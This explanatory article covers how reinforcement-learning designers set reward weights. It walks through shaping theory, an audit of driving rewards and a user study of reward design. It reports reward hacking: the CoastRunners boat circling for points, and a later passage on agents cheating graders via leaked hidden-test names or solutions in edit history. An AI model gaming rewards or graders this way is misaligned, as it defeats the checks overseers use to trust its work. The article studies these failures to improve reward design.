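# How people choose reward weights, and whether the rewards they choose match what they intend

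## What does a person choose when choosing reward weights?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program receives a number, called the reward, after each step and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings in more of it. Researchers use the method to train game players, robot arms, driving software and language models. In every such project, somebody (the designer) has to decide what earns reward, usually by writing a reward function, which is a rule that calculates the reward at each step. The rule often comes down to a few reward weights, numbers that set how much each aspect of behaviour adds to or takes away from the reward. A fairly small set of experiments and audits, mostly from the 2020s, has examined how people choose these weights and whether the weights match what they wanted.

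### From weights to behaviour

The learning program is usually called the agent. At each time step, the agent is in some state (for driving software, the road and the nearby cars), takes an action such as braking, and enters a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts that policy. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

Training aims at the total reward over a trajectory, which may mean accepting a poor step now for a better one later. This total is the return:

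G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + ...

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy is one with the highest average return.

Many reward functions have a simple linear form:

r = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + ... + wₙ·fₙ

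Each f is a feature, a measurable aspect of behaviour such as distance covered or a collision, and each w is the weight given to that feature. In research on self-driving cars, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found designers writing rewards of this kind and adjusting the weights by hand until the car drove acceptably.

Under a linear reward, a trajectory's return is w₁ times the (discounted) total of the first feature, plus w₂ times the total of the second, and so on. Multiplying all the weights by 7 multiplies every return by 7 and leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged, so a single weight means nothing on its own. Abel and Ho (2026) make the general point in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" has meaning only through the preferences over behaviour that it induces. Adding a constant to the reward at every step, unlike rescaling, can change the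 ranking. It makes no difference if all runs last equally long, but if the agent can end a run early, an extra +1 per step favours longer runs and an extra −1 favours shorter ones.

A designer who chooses reward weights is setting exchange rates between outcomes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than staying parked. Driving has the higher average return whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six, a threshold that few people who chose −50 would have had in mind.

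### Why the numbers are hard to read

Suppose a designer wants a boat to finish a race. A run lasts at most 200 steps, and crossing the finish line ends it. The reward is 10 for finishing and 1 for each checkpoint the boat passes. Finishing counts ten times as much as a checkpoint, but the boat can finish only once, while it can pass the same checkpoint repeatedly. A boat that circles past one checkpoint every 5 steps passes it 40 times and collects 40, more than the 18 it would collect by racing straight through a course with 8 checkpoints.

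A designer can't see this from the two weights alone. They have to multiply each weight by the number of times its feature can occur, which depends on the track, the boat's speed and the length of a run, none of which appear in the reward function. The discount factor also matters. At γ = 0.99, circling is still worth about 17, while a finishing bonus 100 steps away shrinks to 3.7. A bigger bonus doesn't solve the problem either. Without discounting, a large enough bonus makes it best to circle for as long as possible and cross the line just before time runs out. A penalty of more than 0.2 per step would remove the gain from circling, but a designer would think to add it only after spotting the circling.

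The example is a simplified version of a real case that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward because OpenAI assumed it would track success in the race. Players score by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

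The true reward would be a full description of what the designers wanted from the boat, if anyone could write one. It is usually unobserved. The designers instead used the score as a proxy reward, meaning the reward function that a designer actually writes down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the proxy as evidence from which a program might infer the true reward.

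An imperfect proxy reward would still be safe if a policy with a higher proxy return never had a lower true return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows that when the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy meets this condition only in trivial cases, where either the proxy or the true reward is constant or the two order all policies identically. Useful safe proxies do exist when the agent can choose only from a limited set of policies.

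### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

An agent that starts out steering at random may never finish, so if the reward is sparse, given only for finishing, the agent may have nothing to learn from. A dense reward, given at many steps such as checkpoints, provides feedback along the way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* notes that sparse rewards are simpler to understand and write, but that current algorithms struggle with such infrequent signals. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) still describes a tradeoff for designers between rewards that are easy to optimize and rewards that are faithful to the goal.

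Adding rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning is called shaping, and careless shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that has to travel along a short row of positions to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward earns 2 points overall and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. Without discounting, the bicycle can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998 with a more complicated bicycle task. They rewarded progress towards the goal but didn't punish movement away from it, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the start.

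Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that those slides teach, supplied the remedy. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, for instance a rough measure of closeness to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s', replace the reward r by

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it climbs to a state of higher potential and pays when it falls back. Over a whole trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, ... the additions come to

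[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ...

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that the potential is zero wherever a run ends. (In a run that never ends, discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero.) Since the agent has no influence over where it starts, every trajectory from the same start shifts by the same amount, and the optimal policy doesn't change. In Klassen's example, a potential that rises by 3 at each position changes the reward for the step back from −1 to −4, so going forward and back gives a total of −2, as it did before the bonus.

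The argument does not depend on how the environment responds to actions, so the guarantee still holds in an environment with different dynamics, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out. An ad hoc bonus may do no harm in a particular environment, but *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that does not have the potential form may change which policy is best. The checkpoint rewards do not have this form, since the boat loses no reward when it returns for another pass.

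Potential-based shaping also means that two very different reward functions can express the same goal. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists all the changes to a reward function that preserve the ordering of all policies in a given environment: potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward.

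### What would count as a match

We have to judge a designer's weights by the behaviour they produce, because there is no list of correct weights to compare them with. The available standards for judging that behaviour sometimes conflict.

One common standard concerns only the top of the ordering. A reward is valid if, in the situations the designer had in mind, its optimal policy does as well at the intended task as the true reward's optimal policy. If it does worse, the regret is the amount of true reward lost. Suppose the true reward in the race is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. A boat that circles until time runs out has a regret of 1, the maximum, but one that circles for 195 steps and then finishes has no regret. This suggests that rewarding only the finish doesn't quite capture what the designer intended.

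Validity in this sense doesn't determine how suboptimal behaviors are ranked. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, it doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. This matters a lot for an agent that learns while doing the task, because its behavior is far from optimal much of the time.

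A more demanding standard also requires the optimal policy to be right in new situations. The race weights would produce the intended behaviour on a canal too narrow for the boat to turn round, but not in open water. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this kind of failure normal, because designers check the reward against the scenarios they think of and the agent later meets others. Even a careful designer may be unable to meet the standard. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a matching reward in each of several environments but no single reward that matches it in all of them.

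Another standard compares whole rankings of trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient scores how well a reward's ranking agrees with a person's, from −1 to 1. Whether a ranking can distinguish two rewards depends on which outcomes it includes. In their driving example, changing the crash from −50 to −100 doesn't change the order of safe trip, parked car and crash. But it lowers the average for the gamble with one crash in ten from 4 to −1, which puts the gamble below staying parked. Rankings of guaranteed outcomes therefore can't distinguish these two rewards, even though a driver following them would make different choices.

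The least demanding check is a list of rules that the agent must not break. It doesn't require a full account of the goal, but it covers only the problems somebody thought to list. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a case where one such rule would have helped. A simulated robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

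Whichever standard a study adopts, it also needs a stand-in for the person's intention, because the true reward can't be looked up, and any finding that a reward "matches" is relative to that stand-in. Some studies use a stated metric, such as the number of races won, which is clear but may itself be a poor proxy. In the same 2026 benchmark study, a scripted humanoid that hopped along facing backwards earned a walking reward comparable to that of the high-scoring trained policies. Other studies use demonstrated behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that even flawless demonstrations leave the reward partly undetermined, because several rewards can share one optimal policy. Others ask another person for preferences or ratings, but people differ. Two of the benchmark's authors rated recorded behaviour, and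 their scores correlated at 0.83 on whether the agent had done the task but only at 0.54 on whether it had done it in the way they expected. Two raters are very few, but the lower agreement on the second question is unsurprising.

Sometimes no reward matches what a person intends. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out when this is true for Markov rewards, which depend only on the most recent step. Under their reading of the hypothesis, it holds if and only if the designer's preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility: the preferences cover every pair of options, contain no cycles, do not flip when both options are mixed in the same proportion with a third, and treat any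 option ranked between two others as equal to some mix of those two. The fifth requires that putting the same step in front of two futures scales the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor. Markov rewards cannot express some simple tasks. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, a Markov reward cannot depend on which way the agent moved before, so no such reward ranks the four acceptable policies above all the others. Adding the previous direction to the state makes the task expressible.

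## How do practitioners set reward weights, and what do audits of published rewards find?

Most people who design a reward set its weights by trial and error. They choose features, guess a weight for each, and train an agent on the weighted sum. Then they watch how the agent behaves, change a weight and train again. A driving reward might start with 1 point per metre and −10 for a collision, and the designer finds that the car rams whatever is in its way. They raise the penalty to −1,000, and now the car stays parked. They try −100, and keep adjusting until the driving looks good enough. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mentions the field's joke name for this, "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks.

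In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 of them (92%) had used trial and error on their latest one. The sample is small and covers only research settings, namely two US universities and the research divisions of two large companies. Many other researchers never have to design a reward because, as Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most studies use established benchmarks with a ready-made one.

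The survey also asked people how they had judged their reward and why they had changed it, and they could give several answers. Eighteen had watched the agent after training, and 15 had plotted a performance metric. Only two had scored example trajectories, which can test a reward without any training. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving while it still performed poorly, and seven because the agent was exploiting a loophole. Many of the numbers in a finished reward are therefore probably there because they helped an agent learn, and we shouldn't read them as a record of how much the designer cares about each outcome.

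Driving researchers also choose rewards by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, W. Bradley Knox and four colleagues wrote to the researchers behind a set of published rewards, and all eight teams that described their process had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues object that a reward is supposed to define the problem, so researchers shouldn't change it to suit one attempted solution. They also warn that the final weights may suit only the algorithm used during tuning, and Booth and colleagues later confirmed that this can happen. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a shaping reward that the designer keeps separate from the true one, and when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what counts as success.

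### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues also audited the rewards. They collected every paper on reinforcement learning for self-driving they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from respected venues that specialise in driving, for a total of 19. They picked ten arbitrarily and reconstructed each reward in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. They then applied eight checks to the rewards, without training any agents.

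| Check | A reward fails if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | it pays for a style of driving, and the designers give no reason to think that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping and 2 more arguably did; of the 8 shaped rewards in the closer study, none came with such a reason |
| 2. Preference order | a trip that people agree is worse earns a higher return | 7 of 9 failed |
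| 3. Risk tolerance | driving earns more than staying parked even at a crash rate that people would not accept | the other 2 of the 9 failed |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | trained agents show a bad habit that earns reward | 1 mild case |
| 5. Missing features | it leaves out an outcome that matters | no count |
| 6. Redundant features | two features measure the same outcome | no count |
| 7. Trial and error | the designers tuned it to improve an agent's performance | all 8 teams that answered |
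| 8. Incomplete description | the paper omits details of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end a run | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw. Failing one of the others is only a warning, although the 2023 journal version also treats a missing feature as a flaw. Checks 2 and 3 cover nine rewards because the car in the tenth task could not collide with anything.

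The shaping rewards encouraged habits such as keeping to the middle of the lane, steering straight or overtaking. These habits usually, but not always, go with good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically. The one loophole involved a racing agent that failed to take the best line round the track, partly because it was rewarded for staying near the middle.

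Knox and colleagues suspect that they found no blatant loopholes because designers would have noticed them during tuning and changed the weights. This is a point in favour of trial and error, which removes faults that show up on screen within a few runs. But watching runs is not enough to tune away a crash that happens once in 10,000 km.

Without the step length and the conditions that end a run, a reader can't work out which behavior the weights favor. Only one of the ten papers gave all the details, and for the other nine the audit relied on replies from the papers' researchers.

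### Crashing and standing still

The preference check compares a car that drives faultlessly until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues assume that everyone would prefer the second outcome, and they calculate the undiscounted return for each.

One of the rewards comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 2 times the share of the car that has strayed onto the pavement or into the other lane. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, swerves out of its lane and wrecks itself halfway earns

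500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501

while a parked car earns 0. On these figures, wrecking the car costs as much reward as 0.02 millimetres of progress. Discounting wouldn't reverse the order, since the car collects its points for progress before it pays for the crash.

Two of the nine rewards passed this test, so Knox and colleagues asked at what crash rate driving would stop earning more than standing still. One of the two, by Isele and colleagues (2018), was for crossing an intersection. It takes off 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. The audit assumes a path of about 20 metres, which a successful car covers in 4 seconds (20 steps), and a time limit of 20 seconds (100 steps). The three returns are:

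- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- standing still: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Let p be the chance of success at which driving and standing still have the same average return:

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

This gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, so driving earns more as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one attempt in six. At that break-even rate, the car completes about 5.06 crossings for each crash and gets halfway through the one where it crashes, for a total of 5.56 crossings. At 20 metres per crossing, that is one crash about every 110 metres.

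The other reward came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and its break-even point was one crash every 1.02 km. (The audit's appendix lists its crash return as −515.71, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure leads to 1.02 km.) For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would earn as much by driving as by staying parked.

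These figures depend on assumptions, but the rewards still favour crossing at high crash risks when the assumptions change. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Isele and colleagues used, the break-even rate falls from one crash in six attempts to about one in eight. In their harder version, with a blocked view and a 60-second limit, standing still loses 3 points instead of 1. If a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds, the break-even rate rises to about one crash in three attempts with the same weights. The comparison with teenagers is rougher, because their crash rates cover all kinds of roads, while the simulated cars drove only a few dozen metres in places where crashes are especially likely, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a wide margin for that difference.

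Moving the CARLA reward's break-even point to one crash per 100,000 km would require raising the total penalty for a crash from about 2 to about 100 million. A designer who tunes the reward by watching a simulated car seems unlikely to arrive at that number. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing every outcome in money instead, so that the terms share a unit and need no weights. The US Department of Transportation already assigns a dollar value to preventing a death, which was $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, a one-in-a-million risk of a death costs $11.60.

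### What the researchers wanted

The audit shows that seven of the rewards contradict a preference that nearly everyone holds. It can't show what the researchers intended, or whether they regarded the reward as a statement of what they wanted. Most of the papers with shaped rewards compared their policies by other metrics, and only three of the eight in the closer study reported the return. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game. Another was for a motorway task in which the car could not drive slower than 40 km/h, so the audit had to treat "standing still" as not sending the car out. In cases like these, the audit's comparison involves situations the designer did not have in mind.

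A low crash penalty may also be deliberate. An untrained agent crashes often, so under a realistic penalty its best option is not to move, and it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. This seems right in principle, but they had not tested it and leave that to future work.

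### Later audits

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, examined a larger set of driving rewards and found similar weaknesses, though they did not repeat the crash calculation. Many papers use a single hand-set collision penalty, the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, and nine have no term for passenger comfort. Abouelazm et al. also found no agreed definition of safety, progress or comfort for designers to adopt.

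*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked published rewards by looking at how policies trained on them behaved. Of 67 trained policies on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural.

Other recent audits have looked at graders, the programs that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites one audit that found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and another that found agents could cheat on 16% of 1,968 tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks, including public ones. One public collection revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct solution in the project's edit history. A pass-or-fail grader has no weights, so these faults arise differently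 from those in the driving rewards.

*HERALD* (2026) applies an approach much like Knox and colleagues' to rewards for language models that search and cite sources. Before any training, it tests whether an answer that breaks a rule would earn a higher reward than one that follows it. In its experiments, adding one exact check to the reward closed all three main loopholes, and two further checks were redundant.

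### A task where most weights worked

Work on simulated human movement gives a more relaxed picture. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained over 500 policies, most of them to control a simulated arm with 26 muscles. Researchers in human-computer interaction use such models to try out an interface before they test it on people. One training run can take 12 to 72 hours, which makes trial and error expensive. The reward had three terms:

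r = w₁ · (bonus for completing the task) − w₂ · (distance from fingertip to target) − w₃ · (muscular effort)

In the main task, the arm had four seconds to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The reward needed both the bonus and the distance term, and success stayed below 25% when either was missing. Agents never learned to find most of the buttons without the distance term, and when the bonus was removed they touched the buttons from the side but failed to press them.

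When the reward had bonus and distance terms but no effort term, Selder and colleagues got 100% success with every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100, though 0.25 was too small. Varying the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference. The effort weight mattered more. Weights of 2 or more tended to lower success, and above 10, three of the four effort formulas left the arm unable to do the task or able to press only the nearest button.

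In a second task, the fingertip had to follow a moving target, and the agent collected the bonus at every step the fingertip stayed inside the target. A bonus weight of 8 did worse than weights between 0.125 and 1. Selder and colleagues therefore advise a large bonus if collecting it ends the trial and a small one if the agent can collect it repeatedly. They advise adding an effort term only if the movement is unstable.

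They tested this advice on two new tasks. With a bonus weight of 30, a simulated typist reduced its error rate to 10% of characters after 2 million training steps, whereas an earlier method had needed 5 million steps and two-stage training. With a bonus weight of 1, an arm that steered a toy car by joystick parked it correctly in all ten test runs. All of these are simple reaching and pressing tasks, and the study varied only one weight at a time, so it doesn't show that a wide range of weights works in general.

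### When exact weights matter

Weights matter when the features conflict. If one policy gets the best possible total on every feature, it also has the highest return under any positive weights, so changing the weights can't change which policy is best. Pressing a button comes close to this, because a finger has to approach the button to press it. But effort conflicts with the other features, since the arm uses the least effort when it hangs still, and effort's weight was the one that had to be set carefully. In driving, every metre of progress brings some risk of a crash, so the weights determine how much risk is worth taking.

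Even then, the weights may not have to be exact. Suppose a careful driver crashes once in a million kilometres and a reckless one once in a thousand. Under the CARLA reward, any crash penalty between about 1 million and 1 billion ranks careful driving above staying parked, and staying parked above reckless driving. The published penalty of about 2 is 500,000 times smaller than the bottom of that range. The driving audit is therefore evidence that designers choose weights that are wildly off, but it gives little reason to think the weights need to be very precise. Precision matters more when the choice is between similar policies, such as a slightly faster driver and a slightly safer one.

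Even the order of magnitude of a reward weight can be hard to get right, because features come in different units and occur at different rates. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) points out that the default weights in Lunar Lander, a standard exercise in landing a simulated spacecraft, differ so much in scale that equal weights don't work.

Weights can also affect how well an agent learns, even when they don't change which policy is best. In the button task, raising the bonus weight from 8 to 100 doubled the training needed, from 12 million steps to 24 million. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that giving syntax 60% of the reward weight lowered a language model's syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662. It tentatively suggests that the new weights pushed a small model away from the good solution it had started near.

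The best weight may depend on other settings too. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) adjusts a robot's behaviour after training. A weight of 1 worked best with small adjustment steps, but its score fell to 55.6% with large ones, where a weight of 0.1 still worked well. By contrast, *ProSR* (2026) varied the weights of two extra reward terms fourfold while training a model to reason about images, and average accuracy stayed between 68.5 and 69.3.

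The number of workable weights also depends on how strictly a designer judges the result. Selder and colleagues counted a button press as a success whichever part of the hand made it. With two of the three distance formulas and no effort term, the arm pressed the red button with the back of a finger, often after several attempts. A designer who wanted natural movement would have fewer weights to choose from.

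## When experts design a reward in an experiment, does it describe the task they were given?

The driving audit relied on assumptions about what the researchers wanted from their cars. Booth and colleagues avoided this by giving 30 people the same clearly stated goal, a very small task and an hour to train an agent for it. In the hardest layout, 16 of the 30 submitted rewards favoured the wrong behaviour.

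### A task with a known answer

Booth and colleagues used a modified version of Hungry-Thirsty, a game on a small grid that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves between squares. A run lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and each meal prevents hunger for one step. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to eat as many meals as possible.

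The best policy is for the agent to go to the water and drink when it is thirsty, and otherwise to go to the food and eat until it is thirsty again.

A reward in this experiment is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. Participants couldn't reward the agent for being in a particular place or taking a particular action. The table shows three of the possible rewards.

| State | Count of meals | Participant P23 | Singh, Lewis and Barto |
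|---|---|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | −0.01 |
| thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The reward in the first column gives 1 for every step without hunger, so the undiscounted return is the number of meals. It is sparse, but every available learning algorithm could learn from it. Participants therefore had a perfect answer that took four keystrokes and needed no tuning, which is rare in real projects.

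### One hour with a notebook

Booth and colleagues recruited participants from four US research universities, paid them $40 each and ran the sessions one at a time, mostly in person. Participants used a notebook, a web page for running code, to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and settings such as the discount factor. They had to train at least three agents and talk aloud as they worked, while a researcher took notes. During training, the notebook plotted the number of meals alongside the return under the participant's own reward, so participants could see whether the two diverged.

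Five minutes before the end, participants submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings. Booth and colleagues had promised to train a new agent from each submission and to pay an extra $10 to anyone whose agent ranked in the top ten for total performance.

The first 12 participants worked on a 6×6 grid, where the food was 5 to 16 steps from the water. They struggled, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid, with distances of 3 to 9 steps.

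Each new agent got a random placement of food and water and kept it throughout training. Four of the 12 possible placements put the food and water in opposite corners, so someone who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing an opposite-corner layout. But the instructions said that the corners were random, and the reward was supposed to work for every placement.

Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two kept their first. All but one (97%) shaped the reward by rewarding or penalizing the agent for something other than meals. In the driving papers, shaping might have been the only way to get an agent to learn at all, but participants here used it even though the agent could learn without it.

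### Checking the rewards without training

An agent can do badly because of a poor reward, but also because of a poor algorithm or an unlucky training run. To isolate the reward, Booth and colleagues used value iteration, which calculates the best policy directly. It gives each state s a value V(s), an estimate of the discounted reward the agent can still collect from there, and updates the estimates again and again:

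V(s) ← the highest, over all actions, of the average of r + γV(s')

Here γ is the discount factor and s' is the next state. Once the values have almost stopped changing, the best action in each state is the one that gives the maximum. The method needs complete knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, which is available for a small grid but not for a road full of traffic.

For a given placement of food and water, Booth and colleagues calculated one policy from the number of meals, with γ = 0.99, and another from the participant's reward, with the discount factor the participant had submitted. They ran each policy 100 times. They counted the reward as valid for that placement if the agent ate equally well under both policies, so a shaped reward could still be valid.

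| Valid rewards | 6×6 grid | 4×4 grid | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water closest | 10 of 12 | 15 of 18 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Food and water farthest apart | 4 of 12 | 10 of 18 | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Five people therefore submitted a reward that failed even in the easiest layout. Most of the other failures came from rewards that work when the food is near but not when it is far away.

### Why distance breaks a reward

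P23's reward, in the second column of the earlier table, is one of these. It sensibly ranks being hungry and thirsty as the worst of the four states and being neither as the best. But it gives 0.5 for every step on which the agent is hungry and not thirsty, so an agent can collect reward indefinitely by standing at the water and drinking.

A rough calculation, which ignores discounting, shows when this becomes worthwhile. Suppose that the agent sets out from the water towards food d steps away. It turns back if it gets thirsty on the way, and otherwise eats until it gets thirsty and then returns. Its chance of reaching the food in time is 0.9^d, which is 73% for 3 steps and 39% for 9. Once there, it eats 10 meals on average. Averaged over successful and failed trips, a round trip looks like this:

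| Steps per round trip | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| thirsty, not hungry | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| neither | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| total | 13.7 | 17.1 |

With the food 3 steps away, P23's reward pays an average per step of

(6.6 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 3.4 × 0.5 − 3.0 × 0.05) / 13.7 ≈ 0.62

With the food 9 steps away, the same sum gives about 0.39. Standing at the water gives between 0.45 and 0.5, depending on whether an agent that keeps drinking can still get thirsty briefly. So under this reward the agent should walk to nearby food and ignore distant food, which agrees with what Booth and colleagues found. In the far layout, an agent following the best policy for the real task eats about 45 meals in 200 steps, while an agent following the best policy under P23's reward eats none.

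The repair is small. Changing the second number from 0.5 to 0.25 makes the trips worthwhile again, even over 9 steps. But P23 would have had to work out how often thirst cuts a trip short, and nothing in the four numbers suggests doing that. The numbers look equally reasonable for both distances. (Most participants set their numbers by grading the four states, and the layout plays no part in such a grading.)

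### How much the 53% figure can bear

Some objections to this study, if right, imply a lower failure rate. Others only limit how far the rate generalizes to other designers and tasks.

The discount factor is the main worry about the number itself. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture by Knox, who co-authored the study, distinguishes a discount factor that belongs to the problem from one that belongs to the algorithm. The problem's discount factor helps define what the designer wants, while the algorithm's is a setting that people often lower to make learning more stable and may have nothing to do with their goal. Participants in the study submitted a single discount factor, and the validity test treated it as part of the task definition.

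That could make a sound reward fail. Under the repaired version of P23's reward, with 0.25 as the second number, the best policy at γ = 0.99 is to walk to food 9 steps away. At γ = 0.5, a meal 9 steps away loses 99.8% of its value, and the best policy is to stay at the water. A participant who submitted this reward with the lower discount factor would have failed because of a choice about training. The plain count of meals avoids this problem because the agent can earn reward only by eating.

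Booth and colleagues don't say how many failures depend on the discount factor. P23's failure doesn't, since the calculation above uses no discounting. Booth and colleagues have released their data, so someone could repeat the test with γ = 0.99 for everyone. Until then, it seems best to treat 53% as an upper estimate of the share of four-number rewards that were themselves at fault in the far layout.

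The test is also strict about layouts, since the 53% failure rate is for the hardest placement. The rate for the easiest is 17%, so the rate for a typical placement is presumably in between. This difference matters more for predicting how an agent would do on average than for judging whether the reward describes the task, because the task included every placement. The failures also don't seem to be near misses that a more lenient test would have passed. Knox summarizes them as rewards whose optimal policies don't perform well in the hard layout.

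With only 30 people, the estimate of the failure rate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 16 failures out of 30 is about 36% to 70%. The failure rate was higher on the larger grid (8 of 12, compared with 8 of 18), as expected if distance is the problem, but the groups are too small to establish a difference.

Booth and colleagues asked participants for a good agent, not a faithful description of the task, and paid a bonus if the agent performed well in total. That bonus favours rewards that make learning fast. Singh, Lewis and Barto had already found that the best reward for a learning agent needn't be the count of meals. In a continuing version of the game, the reward that performed best was the one in the last column of the first table. It penalises the agent less for being hungry when it isn't also thirsty, which encourages it to go to the water.

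That reward also shows why the bonus doesn't account for the failures. Under it, an agent standing at the water loses 0.01 per step, so it gets a hint about drinking but still does better by leaving. People could therefore help the agent learn without making the wrong policy optimal. Such help wasn't always necessary. When Booth and colleagues compared 107 rewards that participants had written, the count of meals was the best one for two of the four algorithms. In a far layout, an invalid reward doesn't help the participant, because an agent that learns it thoroughly stops eating. The participant might still win the bonus if the new agent got an easy layout, or if it never learned the reward thoroughly enough to find the higher-reward behaviour.

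So the bonus doesn't change how many rewards were invalid, but it weakens one interpretation of that number. *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, a doctoral thesis (Booth, 2024), concludes that experts often write specifications that "fail to encode their true intent, even in a trivial setting". But the participants' intent was partly to produce a fast learner, and some may have treated the reward as one more setting to adjust. The study shows that such people often end up with a reward that misstates the task, but it can't show how many would have made the same mistake if they had only been asked to describe the task.

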